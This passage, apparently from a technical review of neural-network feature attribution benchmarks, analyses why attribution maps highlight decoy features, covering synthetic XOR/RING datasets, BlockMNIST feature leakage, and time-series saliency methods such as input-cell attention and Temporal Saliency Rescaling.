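| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| TreeSHAP | 100 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
| mRMR | 100 | 12.5 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 | 14.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
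| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 21.2 | 67.4 | 35.8 | 58.6 | 16.7 |
| CancelOut (softmax) | 14.4 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 2.4 |
| FSNet | 21.2 | 31.1 | 25.4 | 33.3 | 2.4 |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepPINK | 17.4 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |

The random scores are this high because the averages include small datasets. When the RING data has only two features, for example, every ranking is perfect. The attribution methods' 25% on RING is therefore only a little better than chance.

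The averages also don't show how suddenly the methods fail. A method that found both XOR features in every dataset of up to 64 features, and ranked features at random in larger ones, would average 55%. The attribution methods scored close to that, and Passemiers and colleagues report that most methods deteriorated sharply on XOR from 128 features on. LassoNet's 81.8% matches the average of perfect scores at nine of the eleven dataset sizes and zero at the other two.

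### Did the methods fail, or the networks?

On RING, every model except the random forest performed close to chance once there were more than 32 features. A network performing at chance has not learned to use the two planted features. Its output depends mostly on decoys, so a map that highlights decoys may describe it accurately. The low scores on RING are therefore little evidence about the quality of the attribution methods.

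The ten methods' scores differ by at most about three points on the first four datasets, which also suggests that the network causes the low scores. Ablation, permutation and Shapley sampling don't use gradients, so a flaw in gradients can't explain why all ten score so low. The choice of method can still matter. On XOR, the forest's own importance scores find 54.5% of the relevant features, while TreeSHAP finds 40.2% for the same trees.

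Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that if a model relies on irrelevant features, any method that builds on it will rank those features highly, and they compare feature selection to a "chicken-and-egg problem". Still, they ask in their title how good interpretation methods are, and conclude in their abstract that both feature selection and interpretation based on neural networks are "far from being reliable". That conclusion is fair for a biologist who trains a network on 1,000 patients and uses the attribution map to find relevant genes, because she needs the whole procedure to work. But it is too strong as a judgment of the attribution methods, because the experiment on RING hardly tested them.

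The later journal version of the study, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. It describes the same standard network with an L2 penalty of 0.00001, down from 0.01 in the preprint. The average score of the ten attribution methods on RING rose from 25% to 32%, while the scores of LassoNet and the random forest stayed the same. If the weaker penalty caused the rise, this one training setting mattered more than the choice among the ten attribution methods. On XOR, the attribution methods now scored between 55.3% and 57.6%. The journal version also corrects the claim that mutual information finds both RING features at every size. It does so only up to 1,024 features.

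In a control experiment in the 2024 paper, the researchers trained the network on data containing only decoys and turned off early stopping. With 64 features, it fitted the labels of all 1,000 points, although there was nothing to learn. By the paper's formula, a network with 64 inputs has 1,329 adjustable parameters, more than one for each sample, and a network with 2,048 inputs has 33,073. LassoNet, which chooses how many inputs to use by checking its error on held-out data, did not fit the decoys at any size.

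The standard network still performed poorly after better tuning. Passemiers and colleagues automatically searched for up to 12 hours per dataset over the number of layers, the learning rate, the regularisation and other settings. On the datasets with many features, the best networks reached a prediction AUROC of only about 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. LassoNet scored above 0.9 on XOR with up to 512 features, so the task is possible.

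Early stopping may also contribute. Neither XOR feature is informative alone, so the network has little to learn from at the start of training. If the error stays flat for five epochs, training ends before the network has learned to use the two features together. Its map would then mostly reflect its random starting weights. The papers don't test this, but it would be easy to check by allowing more epochs without improvement before stopping.

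The journal version also adds eleven existing datasets. Five come from a 2003 feature selection competition, which made public how many features are relevant but not which ones. The researchers trained a random forest on the features that each method ranked highest. The gap was clearest on MADELON, which has 20 relevant features, while the other four competition datasets have at least 3,500. On MADELON, features chosen by a random forest scored 0.965 (the geometric mean of AUROC and AUPRC), while those chosen by the ten attribution methods scored between 0.61 and 0.65. Testing with a random forest may favour features chosen by one, but LassoNet and Relief, which don't use forests, also scored about 0.95.

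Using more computation for attribution made little difference to the scores. Shapley value sampling took an average of 12,076 seconds across these datasets, compared with 19 for gradient times input, yet gradient times input scored slightly higher on MADELON.

### Why networks have trouble ignoring inputs

The standard explanation starts with rotating the data, which replaces each input with a mixture of all the inputs without losing information. An ordinary fully connected network already mixes its inputs in the first layer. If its starting weights are normally distributed and it is trained by plain gradient descent, it therefore learns equally well from the original and the rotated data, on average over those starting weights.

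In the rotated data, however, every input is relevant, because each contains a bit of the two features that matter. The network does equally well on both versions, so it doesn't benefit from the original having only two relevant inputs. A decision tree does benefit, because each split uses only one input.

Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that if a learner's predictions stay the same when all the data are rotated, the number of training examples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs.

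A linear model that uses one input with a weight of 1 shows the difference between the penalties. After a 45-degree rotation of the inputs, the same model needs two weights of 0.71. The sum of the squared weights is 1 in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same. The sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41, so the L1 penalty is lower for the version with one input. Passemiers and colleagues used an L2 penalty for their standard network, but they trained it with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so is not quite rotation-invariant. Ng's result therefore explains the tendency in their experiments but not the exact numbers.

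The same tendency appears in real data, though not in every kind of network. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) cite a 2022 finding by Grinsztajn and colleagues that noise hurts neural networks more than boosted decision trees on datasets of up to 10,000 samples. They repeated the comparison on twelve datasets, some of them larger, adding random features in varying amounts. On average, fully connected networks lost more accuracy than XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees.

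On a gesture dataset where half of the features were random, a fully connected network classified 46.6% of the test cases correctly without feature selection and 59.4% when a random forest had selected its inputs first. That was one of the larger gains, but networks without any selection still had the worst average rank of the ten options compared.

The FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, was about as robust as XGBoost. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that its attention mechanism may filter out uninformative features. Another reason, based on the rotation argument, is that the network turns each feature into its own vector before mixing them, so it is not invariant to rotation. At least some neural networks can therefore ignore decoys.

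Decoy features made of random noise are also relatively easy to exclude. Every selection method that Cherepanova and colleagues tested picked fewer random features than noisy copies of real features or products of two real features. Copies and products carry some information, though, so selecting them isn't always a mistake.

For XOR, a network can find the two relevant features if its training discourages using more inputs than necessary. An experiment in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) added noise features to the two relevant ones. Only tree-based methods and networks with a trainable gate on each input gave the two relevant features the best possible median rank.

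### When two inputs act jointly

We can test whether an attribution method can miss an interaction that a network has learned by using f = x₁ · x₂, the simplest white-box function with an interaction. This function also separates the classes in the XOR data. After the features are rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, a sample is positive when the product of its first two features is negative, so −f is a valid score for the positive class.

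The gradient of f is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so each input's score depends on the value of the other. The table shows the scores for x₁ and x₂, in that order, at three points.

| Method | (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.05), reference (0, 0) | (−1, −1), reference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.9 | −1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0.045, 0.045 | 1, 1 |
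| Feature ablation | 1, 1 | 0.045, 0.045 | 2, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0225, 0.0225 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0225, 0.0225 | 0, 0 |

At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values split the output equally between the two inputs. They give the same scores for the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, so a reader can't tell from the map that the inputs act jointly.

At (0.9, 0.05), the gradient ranks the second input far above the first. This is right for small changes, because raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the output, while raising x₁ by 0.1 adds only 0.005. The methods that compare with zero assign almost no importance to either input, because the output is almost zero. In the XOR data, the absolute value of the product is below 0.05 for about one sample in five. In such a sample, a decoy with only a slight influence on the output can outrank both relevant features.

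The last column shows a worse failure, where the reference is another ordinary example with the same output. Moving both inputs from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of the output twice, so the total change is zero. Along the path of Integrated Gradients, the slope for each input is positive in the first half and equally negative in the second. In the Shapley procedure, the first input changed shifts the output by −2, and the second shifts it back by 2. Both methods therefore assign zero to both inputs, although changing either one alone would reverse the output's sign. Ablation and the gradient both detect this effect.

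These difficulties do not explain the XOR scores of Passemiers and colleagues, who used zeros as the reference and averaged absolute scores over many samples. For the function −f, each relevant feature would have an average absolute score of 0.5 for the gradient and 0.125 for Integrated Gradients, and every decoy would score exactly zero. Without the absolute values, the average gradient would be close to zero, because positive and negative slopes are equally common. If a network had learned the product cleanly, all ten methods would have ranked the two features first.

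### Accurate networks with misleading gradients

So far, the network has seemed the most likely cause of importance being assigned to irrelevant inputs. It is a much less likely cause on *BlockMNIST*, a dataset introduced in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), because networks solve the task almost perfectly and their gradients still highlight irrelevant pixels.

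Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, placed one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and this digit is the label. The null block contains the same square patch of lines in every image. The signal block takes up half of the image, so the dataset is not sparse.

Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet18, a common convolutional network. Both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks, and the gradients in the null block even resembled digits.

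The researchers proposed that the gradient highlights the places where the signal appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they built a second version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of networks trained on this version clearly highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch. The patch was the same in both versions, so its lines alone can't explain why the gradient highlighted it in the first. The result held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

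The misplaced gradients are unlikely to be left over from the random starting weights. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation also gave importance to the irrelevant patch. When the digit was always on top, all five highlighted it, though layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the patch as well in the ResNet18. Shah and colleagues judged these five methods by looking at example maps, so there are no scores to compare.

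### Why leakage happens

Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this dataset. In their smallest case, an input has ten cells. One of the first five cells, chosen at random, holds the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine hold 0. The last five cells never hold a signal.

The sum of the first five cells always equals the label. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the five cells and 0 for the other five, whichever cell holds the signal. So the map correctly excludes the cells that never matter, but it doesn't show which of the five mattered in this example.

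A different function might depend only on the cell that holds the signal, but the theorem shows that training may not produce one. The theorem concerns very wide networks with one hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on these networks, if it converges, reaches a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes. When the noise is small, one such classifier has a gradient that is the same size wherever a signal can occur and zero elsewhere. The theorem doesn't rule out other classifiers with the same margin. But when Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-cell data, it also gave equal weight to all five cells where the signal can occur.

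In the ten-cell example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference both give the right answer, because the empty cells hold 0 and get no credit. This doesn't apply to BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant patch has nonzero pixels.

Adversarial training removed the leakage. It slightly changes each training input in the way that most increases the network's error. Networks trained this way on BlockMNIST were just as accurate, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. The other attribution methods also stopped leaking, except for relevance propagation in the ResNet18.

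Shah and colleagues leave open how this works in general, but the ten-cell example suggests a reason. They allowed an attacker to change each cell by up to 0.35. Changing five cells can move the sum by 1.75, which is more than the signal of 1, so the attacker can reverse the answer. A network that ignores any value below 0.35 and adds up the rest is safe, because the attacked signal is still at least 0.65. This network is flat around zero, so its gradient is zero in the four empty cells and 1 in the cell with the signal.

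Adversarial training changes the network rather than the attribution method, so although it helps someone who is about to train a model, it can't be used to explain an existing model as it is.

### Is leakage an error?

A large gradient in the null block correctly reflects that a standard network's output might well change if someone drew part of a digit there. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people use attribution maps to find the regions that mattered for the prediction at hand. A reader who sees a bright null block will conclude that the block mattered.

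That complaint is justified, but it concerns how people interpret the gradient as much as the gradient's value. It applies more strongly to occlusion and Integrated Gradients, which compare the actual image with one in which pixels are missing. Even there, the evidence has the same gap as in the SMERF benchmark, because the researchers checked that zeroing the null block left the predicted labels unchanged but did not check the scores.

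Leakage matters more when the relevant set is small and its position varies. In BlockMNIST the signal can be in two places, so a map that highlights both equally has a precision of about 50%. In a moving rare-time dataset with 50 steps and a two-step signal, the signal can be in any of 25 separate windows, so a gradient that weights them all equally has a precision of 4%, the same as a random map. The network may still classify almost every series correctly, like the one described earlier that adds up all 2,500 cells.

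### Finding the source of the error

An evaluator who finds importance on decoys should first check the network's accuracy on new data. The table lists one further check to try for each combination of network accuracy and pattern of errors in the maps.

| Accuracy on new data | Error in the maps | Check | Likely source if the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | All methods rank decoys high | The network also fits a training set of decoys alone | The network has memorised noise |
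| Clearly below the best possible | All methods miss the same planted inputs | Redrawing those inputs leaves the score unchanged | The network doesn't use them |
| High | Planted inputs rank first, but decoys hold much of the total | Redrawing the decoys moves the score | Many small weights in the network |
| High | Decoys rank above planted inputs | Redrawing the decoys leaves the score unchanged | The attribution method or its settings |
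| High, with a moving signal | Credit falls where other examples have their signal | It disappears in a network trained with a fixed position | Leakage |
| High, with interacting inputs | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values miss inputs that ablation finds | The scores return with another reference | The reference input |

Leakage is the only row where the fault isn't placed on the network or the attribution method. The network responds to every place where a signal could appear, and the gradient shows this correctly, but the resulting map doesn't show which inputs mattered in a particular example.

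The check in the fourth row can disagree with a gradient even when both are correct. Redrawing a decoy tests values that the data normally contain, while a gradient tests an arbitrarily small change. If the network has steep slopes that cancel over a short distance, the gradient can be large even though redrawing the decoy leaves the score unchanged. This is probably the explanation if SmoothGrad or ablation assigns the decoy no importance.

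An evaluator can also apply several attribution methods to one network, then apply one method to several networks trained with different settings or starting weights. If the methods agree with each other but the maps differ from network to network, a better attribution method won't improve the maps much. The RING results of Passemiers and colleagues seem to fit this pattern.

With synthetic data, she can also separate the difficulty of learning from the low base rate. She keeps all 2,048 features and generates more training samples until the network classifies new data well. If the hit rate recovers along with the accuracy, the network caused the bad maps. If the accuracy recovers and redrawing the decoys no longer changes the score, but the hit rate stays low, the attribution method caused them.

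## Time series: the right moment but the wrong feature

In multivariate time series, attribution maps often highlight the relevant time steps but also highlight nearly every feature at those steps. A doctor reading such a map learns that the patient's state changed at 3 a.m., but not whether blood pressure or heart rate triggered the alarm.

### Ten methods on four networks

Ismail and colleagues found this pattern in their box datasets. They applied ten attribution methods to four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a TCN and a transformer. Six of the methods pass scores backwards through the network: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, and Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP, which also use Shapley values. The other four are occlusion, ablation, permutation and Shapley value sampling.

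Many combinations of network and method did not identify the informative features in the Rare Feature dataset or in the Middle Box dataset, where the signal fills a rectangle in the centre of the grid. In the Rare Time dataset, the maps highlighted the right time steps but did not separate informative from uninformative features within them.

To measure this, the researchers also scored the maps along each axis separately. A feature counted as informative if it carried a signal at any step, and a step did if any feature carried a signal at that step. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was higher along the time axis than along the feature axis. Along the feature axis, the area under the recall curve (AUR) was very high and the area under the precision curve (AUP) was very low, because the maps gave importance to most of the features at an informative step.

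The low AUP is the better evidence, since under their definition even a perfect map has an AUR of only 0.5. The comparison between the axes also depends on the layout. If 50 features carry a signal at two steps, the base rate is 4% along the time axis and 100% along the feature axis. In the rare-feature case, these rates are reversed. The benchmark has equal numbers of both layouts, so the pooled comparison is reasonable, but a comparison on a single rare layout would mean little.

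Precision and recall varied more with the network than with the attribution method, and the pooled results showed no clear difference between methods. For the LSTM, masking the cells a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as masking randomly ranked cells. As with the RING data, this suggests that much of the problem lies in the networks. But the researchers did not redraw the decoys to see how much each network's output depended on them.

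The masking test used by Ismail and colleagues can't replace that check. It substitutes fresh noise for the highest-scoring cells and records the fall in accuracy. With a signal of μ = 1, a network may need only nine of several hundred relevant cells, so accuracy can stay high even after the test uses a good map to mask most of them. Ismail and colleagues also warn against reading a steep fall as success. In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall.

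### Comparing the scores with chance

A reviewer asked Ismail and colleagues to compare their results with simple masking, which is feature ablation with zeros as the reference. They ran the comparison on two datasets, using the change in the network's loss. The table shows the AUPR values. The last column is for Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), the researchers' own remedy, explained later in this section.

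| Dataset and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Masking | TSR with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box, LSTM with attention | 0.494 | 0.427 | 0.332 | 0.677 |
| Middle Box, TCN | 0.237 | 0.312 | 0.348 | 0.541 |
| Middle Box, transformer | 0.288 | 0.295 | 0.382 | 0.437 |
| Rare Time, LSTM with attention | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.180 | 0.378 |
| Rare Time, TCN | 0.334 | 0.134 | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Rare Time, transformer | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.307 |

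These areas weight each cell by its score, so they can't be compared directly with the AUPRC values in other papers. We can still compare them with the base rate, which is the average for a shuffled map. The next table gives the values we should expect from two simple maps. We assumed the exact layouts, choosing them to match the shares of relevant cells that the researchers report.

| Map | Normal box, 30 × 30 cells | Small box, 15 × 15 cells | Rare time, 45 features × 2 steps |
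|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Every feature at the relevant steps, equally | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The TCN's gradient map scored 0.237 on Middle Box in the comparison for the reviewer and 0.331 in the paper. The published figures don't establish whether this was the normal box or the small one. If it was the normal box, as the name suggests, both scores are below chance, and the map did not even highlight the right time steps. If it was the small box, 0.331 is about what a map would score by highlighting every feature at the right steps.

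On Rare Time, the TCN's gradient scored 0.334, well above chance. But most features are relevant within the window, so a map confined to the right steps should have scored at least 0.5. Much of the attribution must have fallen on other steps. The transformer's gradient scored 0.027, no better than a shuffled map. So "the right moment but the wrong feature" describes a tendency in the example maps and pooled scores, but the maps for some networks don't reliably find the right moment either.

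The finding that methods hardly differ also holds less well on Rare Time. On the same TCN, the gradient scored 0.334, SmoothGrad 0.134 and masking 0.000. Ismail and colleagues mention that methods varied most on Rare Time, but averaging over all the datasets hides this variation in the case where the relevant set is small.

Another reviewer objected that most of the datasets were really images with one axis renamed as time. The researchers responded by testing a dataset in which the relevant features followed an autoregressive process, the others followed smooth random curves, and the class depended on the sum of the relevant values at different steps. They reported the same behaviour. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and its summary of the reviews included a similar reservation but described the idea of using the benchmark as a "unit test" as appealing. This use is sensible because a method that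 fails on a plain rectangle is unlikely to do better on hospital records.

### The same data as an image

Ismail and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on the same grids, treating each series as a picture. Its gradient maps separated the informative cells from the rest, whereas the TCN's maps also showed high gradients for features without a signal at the informative time steps.

In another experiment, they rearranged handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels in several ways. A TCN's maps were readable when it received a digit as one feature over 784 steps, but harder to interpret when it received two features over 392 steps or 28 features over 28 steps. The researchers judged these maps by eye.

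They conclude that attribution fails when time and features are mixed, but leave the mathematical cause open. They also advise against treating every time series as an image, because accuracy often drops. The box data may also give the image network an advantage, because that network detects patterns among neighbouring rows and columns. The relevant features in a box are neighbours, but the order of the sensors in a hospital record usually has no meaning.

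### One matrix for every time step

A short derivation suggests why the pattern arises. It is not taken from Ismail and colleagues, and no experiment has tested it directly. At each step t, a recurrent network such as an LSTM receives a vector xₜ with one value per feature, and multiplies it by a matrix W. It adds a contribution from its previous state hₜ₋₁:

aₜ = W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b

In an LSTM, W contains the input weights of all the gates stacked together. The network uses the same W at every step. Let δₜ be the gradient of the output S with respect to aₜ, which is usually called the error vector. The chain rule then gives the gradient for all features at step t:

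∂S/∂xₜ = Wᵀ δₜ

The gradient for a single feature i at step t is the dot product wᵢ · δₜ, where wᵢ is the column of W that multiplies feature i. This column is the same at every time step. When δₜ is large, every feature with a large column tends to get a large gradient, whether or not it carries a signal at that step.

Training puts little pressure on the network to shrink the decoys' columns. Suppose the small box has ten features and ten steps, and the network sums the values at the ten relevant steps, weighting the relevant features by 1 and the 40 decoys by 0.3. With μ = 1, the signal is 8.6 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 10 times if the decoys had no weight. Accuracy is nearly 100% in both cases.

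The gradient map of this network puts all of its attribution at the right time steps, but 55% of it is on decoys. The 100 relevant cells hold 100 units of attribution, and the 400 decoys at the same steps hold 120. The map is still correct, because the network does respond to the decoys. Drawing new values for the decoys would typically change the output by about 8% of its average size.

Multiplying by the input helps only a little, reducing the decoys' share from 55% to 45% in the example. A relevant cell, with a signal of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, has an average absolute value of 1.17, compared with 0.80 for pure noise. If a decoy's weight is as large as a relevant feature's, the relevant cell outranks the decoy only 64% of the time.

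Integrated Gradients has the same structure. W stays constant along the path from the reference to the input, so the score is the input's distance from the reference times wᵢ · δ̄ₜ, where δ̄ₜ is the average error vector. The formula only approximates ablation and Shapley values, but any change to a feature still reaches the network through the same column of W.

A TCN treats features as channels, and each filter in its first layer reads all of them over a few neighbouring steps. Its gradient is therefore a sum of such products, with one matrix for each position in the filter. In an image network, by contrast, each small filter reads only a few neighbouring features, so an error signal at one place in the grid can reach those features without reaching the other 40. A series with a single feature has no other features to highlight, which is consistent with the readable maps from the 784-step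 digits.

The argument has limits:

- The direction of δₜ can change from step to step. If the network has at least as many hidden units as features, Wᵀδₜ can in principle produce any map, so sharing W makes the error likely without making it inevitable.
- If the decoys' columns are zero, the error disappears. A network could learn this for a fixed box, where the same features matter whenever anything does.
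- The formula doesn't apply in this form to a network that passes each feature on separately before mixing it with others, for example through a connection that skips the first layer.

If leftover weights are the cause, training that discourages them should improve the maps even with the same attribution method. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series*, Ismail (2022) describes saliency guided training, which repeatedly masks the features with small gradients and trains the network to give the same output without them. She reports better scores on the time series benchmark. This result is consistent with the derivation, but the procedure may change other things about the network besides its leftover weights.

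### Why early steps vanish in an LSTM

With recurrent networks, attribution methods can also miss the time steps that matter. In the benchmark, the plain LSTM was hard to interpret with any method. A year earlier, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues had found in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that the LSTM's gradient maps show only the last few steps of a series, even when the signal comes earlier. They call this vanishing saliency.

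An LSTM gives its answer after the last step, T. A change to an early input has to pass through every later state to affect it, so the gradient contains a chain of derivatives:

∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

The part in brackets has one factor for each step between t and T. If most factors are below 1, the product shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The LSTM's memory, c, slows this decay:

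cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

Here c̃ₜ is new content, and the input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ take values between 0 and 1. Ismail and colleagues argue that if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the terms that pass through the weight matrices vanish, and the remaining terms depend on the forget gate.

If the forget gate f is 0.9 at every step, the memory path keeps 4% of the gradient after 30 steps and 0.06% after 70. If f is 0.99, it keeps 74% and 49%. An LSTM can therefore preserve early information only if it learns to keep f close to 1.

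The published approximation overstates the speed of this decay. It multiplies the forget gate at every step by the output gate and by the slope of tanh, which the LSTM applies to its memory before releasing it. The memory passes directly from one step to the next, so these two factors apply only once along that path, at the end. The conclusion about the forget gate still holds.

The researchers tested this on series with 100 features and 100 steps, placing the signal in the first 30 steps, in steps 30 to 70, or in the last 30. Each cell of the table lists, in order, the network's accuracy, a similarity score (higher is better), and a distance (lower is better).

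| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%; 0.000; 1.006 | 98.6%; 0.000; 1.003 | 100%; 0.019; 0.985 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%; 0.000; 1.004 | 53.2%; 0.000; 1.003 | 100%; 0.013; 0.990 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%; 0.048; 0.973 | 100%; 0.048; 0.963 | 100%; 0.045; 0.973 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%; 0.103; 0.914 | 100%; 0.124; 0.891 | 100%; 0.110; 0.903 |

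The LSTM did barely better than guessing on the early box. It had not learned to use the signal, so a map that left out the box was right, and the poor score isn't evidence against the gradient. The same decay that makes early gradients small also makes it hard to learn from early steps.

The middle box is the real case of vanishing saliency. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, and nothing outside the box carries information about the class, so the model must have used the box. Yet the model's gradient map was no closer to the ground-truth mask than a blank map.

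The forget gate may explain this, but so may saturation, the problem from the opening section in which a gradient falls to zero because the output has levelled off. A strong signal in many cells can push the LSTM's units to the flat ends of their activation curves during the box, while the noise afterwards leaves them on the steep part. The 2019 experiments used only the gradient, so they can't distinguish these explanations. One test would be to redraw the box and apply Integrated Gradients to the same network. If Integrated Gradients recovered the box, saturation would be the likelier cause.

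The bidirectional LSTM processes each series both forwards and backwards, so the early box should have been easy for it. It may have failed because the classifier used only the output at the last step. The backward pass has processed only one step at that point, so its output contains almost no information about the beginning of the series.

### A direct path to every step

Input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, changes what the LSTM receives. At step t, the modified network works as follows:

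1. It collects all the inputs up to that point, x₁ to xₜ.
2. A small network gives each of these steps a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It does this r times, which produces r different sets of weights.
3. For each set, the network computes a weighted average of the inputs.
4. It passes these r averages to the LSTM, or in the reported experiments, the mean of them.

At the last step, the LSTM therefore receives a mixture that includes x₁ directly, so the gradient can reach x₁ without passing through 99 states. When the researchers applied the mechanism to only the last ten steps, importance lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but still faded before the start of the series.

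The scores in the table improve for all three boxes, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The distance adds up the differences between the map and the mask and divides by the size of the mask, so a blank map scores 1 and the mask itself scores 0. Input-cell attention scored between 0.891 and 0.914, only about a tenth lower than a blank map. But the metric depends on the scale of the map, so a map with the correct ranking but small values would also score close to 1.

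By the published formula, the similarity score, weighted Jaccard similarity, compares the map with the absolute values of the input rather than with the mask. A map that copied those values would therefore get a perfect score of 1, while the mask itself would score only about 0.17 if the box covered 20% of the grid. The values of 0.10 to 0.12 for input-cell attention may thus be closer to the best possible than they look, but neither metric shows how well the maps rank the relevant cells.

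Input-cell attention also has drawbacks. When the box changed position from series to series, the LSTM with this mechanism reached only 77.6% accuracy, while LSTMs with self-attention or pooling, which combine the states from all steps, reached 100%. Adding self-attention or pooling to input-cell attention sometimes made the maps worse. On the middle box, similarity was 0.048 with self-attention alone, 0.124 with input-cell attention alone, and 0.014 with both.

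An experiment on brain scans gives better evidence that the plain LSTM's maps were at fault. The scans recorded people who performed a task and then rested, and the networks had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no usable information. But more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the LSTM's map came from the rest period.

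Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. The researchers then removed the inputs that the other network's map ranked highest, and the LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The LSTM had depended more on inputs that its own map ranked low than on those it ranked high. Removing inputs creates unusual data, which could account for part of the fall, but both removals created such data.

Input-cell attention requires training a new network, so it can't explain an LSTM that is already in use. It also doesn't separate the features within a step, because every input still passes through a matrix that all the steps share. In her thesis, Ismail likewise attributes the failure of recurrent networks to vanishing saliency and the failure of the other networks to the mixing of time and features.

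### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

TSR leaves the network alone and changes the map. It builds on the observation that attribution methods often find the right steps, and looks for the features only after it has found the steps. It needs a base method R, such as the gradient, and proceeds in three stages:

1. Set all features at step t to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The sum is the time score of step t. Repeat this for every step.
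2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold α, set one feature at a time to zero, compute the map again, and add up the changes in the same way. The sum is the feature score. At all other steps, the feature scores are zero.
3. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

TSR thus measures how much the map changes, not how much the output changes. TSR with the gradient therefore needs a network whose gradient changes with the input, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss. For a linear function such as 3a + b, the gradient is always 3 for a and 1 for b. Setting an input to zero doesn't change the map, so every input gets a score of zero. TSR would work here if it used gradient times input instead.

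TSR can require a lot of computation. Ismail and colleagues estimate that it computes T + T(1 − α)N maps for T steps and N features, where α is now the share of steps that the threshold excludes. With 50 steps, 50 features and no threshold, one series takes 2,550 maps. If the base method is Integrated Gradients, at 20 network calls per map, that is 51,000 calls. In a rare-time case, a threshold that keeps only two steps reduces the number of maps to 150, but those two steps have to be the right ones. Masking features in groups of five would take 550 maps without a threshold.

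Another version needs only T + N maps, here 100, because it scores each step once and each feature once and multiplies the results. It scores a feature by setting that feature to zero at all steps. The map is then the product of a time profile and a feature profile, so it can't show different features mattering at different times. Suppose feature 1 matters at steps 1 to 10 and feature 2 at steps 31 to 40. The best possible product marks both features in both windows, or 40 cells, of which only 20 are relevant. With five features in five separate windows, precision would fall to 20%.

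The published descriptions differ on whether full TSR has the same limitation. Ismail and colleagues' paper and their separately published supplement both describe masking feature i at time t, but the paper's formula sets the feature to zero at every step, while the supplement's sets it to zero only at time t. Ismail and colleagues almost certainly intended the supplement's formula. If the procedure masked the feature at every step, it would recompute the same feature score at each selected step, and the faster version would give the same scores at those steps with far less computation.

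The code for TSR is still worth checking before use. Ismail and colleagues keep their implementation with the digit experiments, separate from the main benchmark. The research centre FZI offers another, but its documentation, *TSR*, doesn't specify how the code masks features. A simple test is to apply the code to a white-box function in which two features matter at different times.

On the TCN, TSR raised the gradient's AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box, where the rectangle changes position. Deep SHAP, the best of the other methods shown, scored 0.344 and 0.288. However, if the box in Moving Box had the normal size, a shuffled map would also score about 0.335. TSR didn't improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. Both methods add random noise to the input, so their maps change between runs even when nothing is masked, and TSR may count that change as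 importance.

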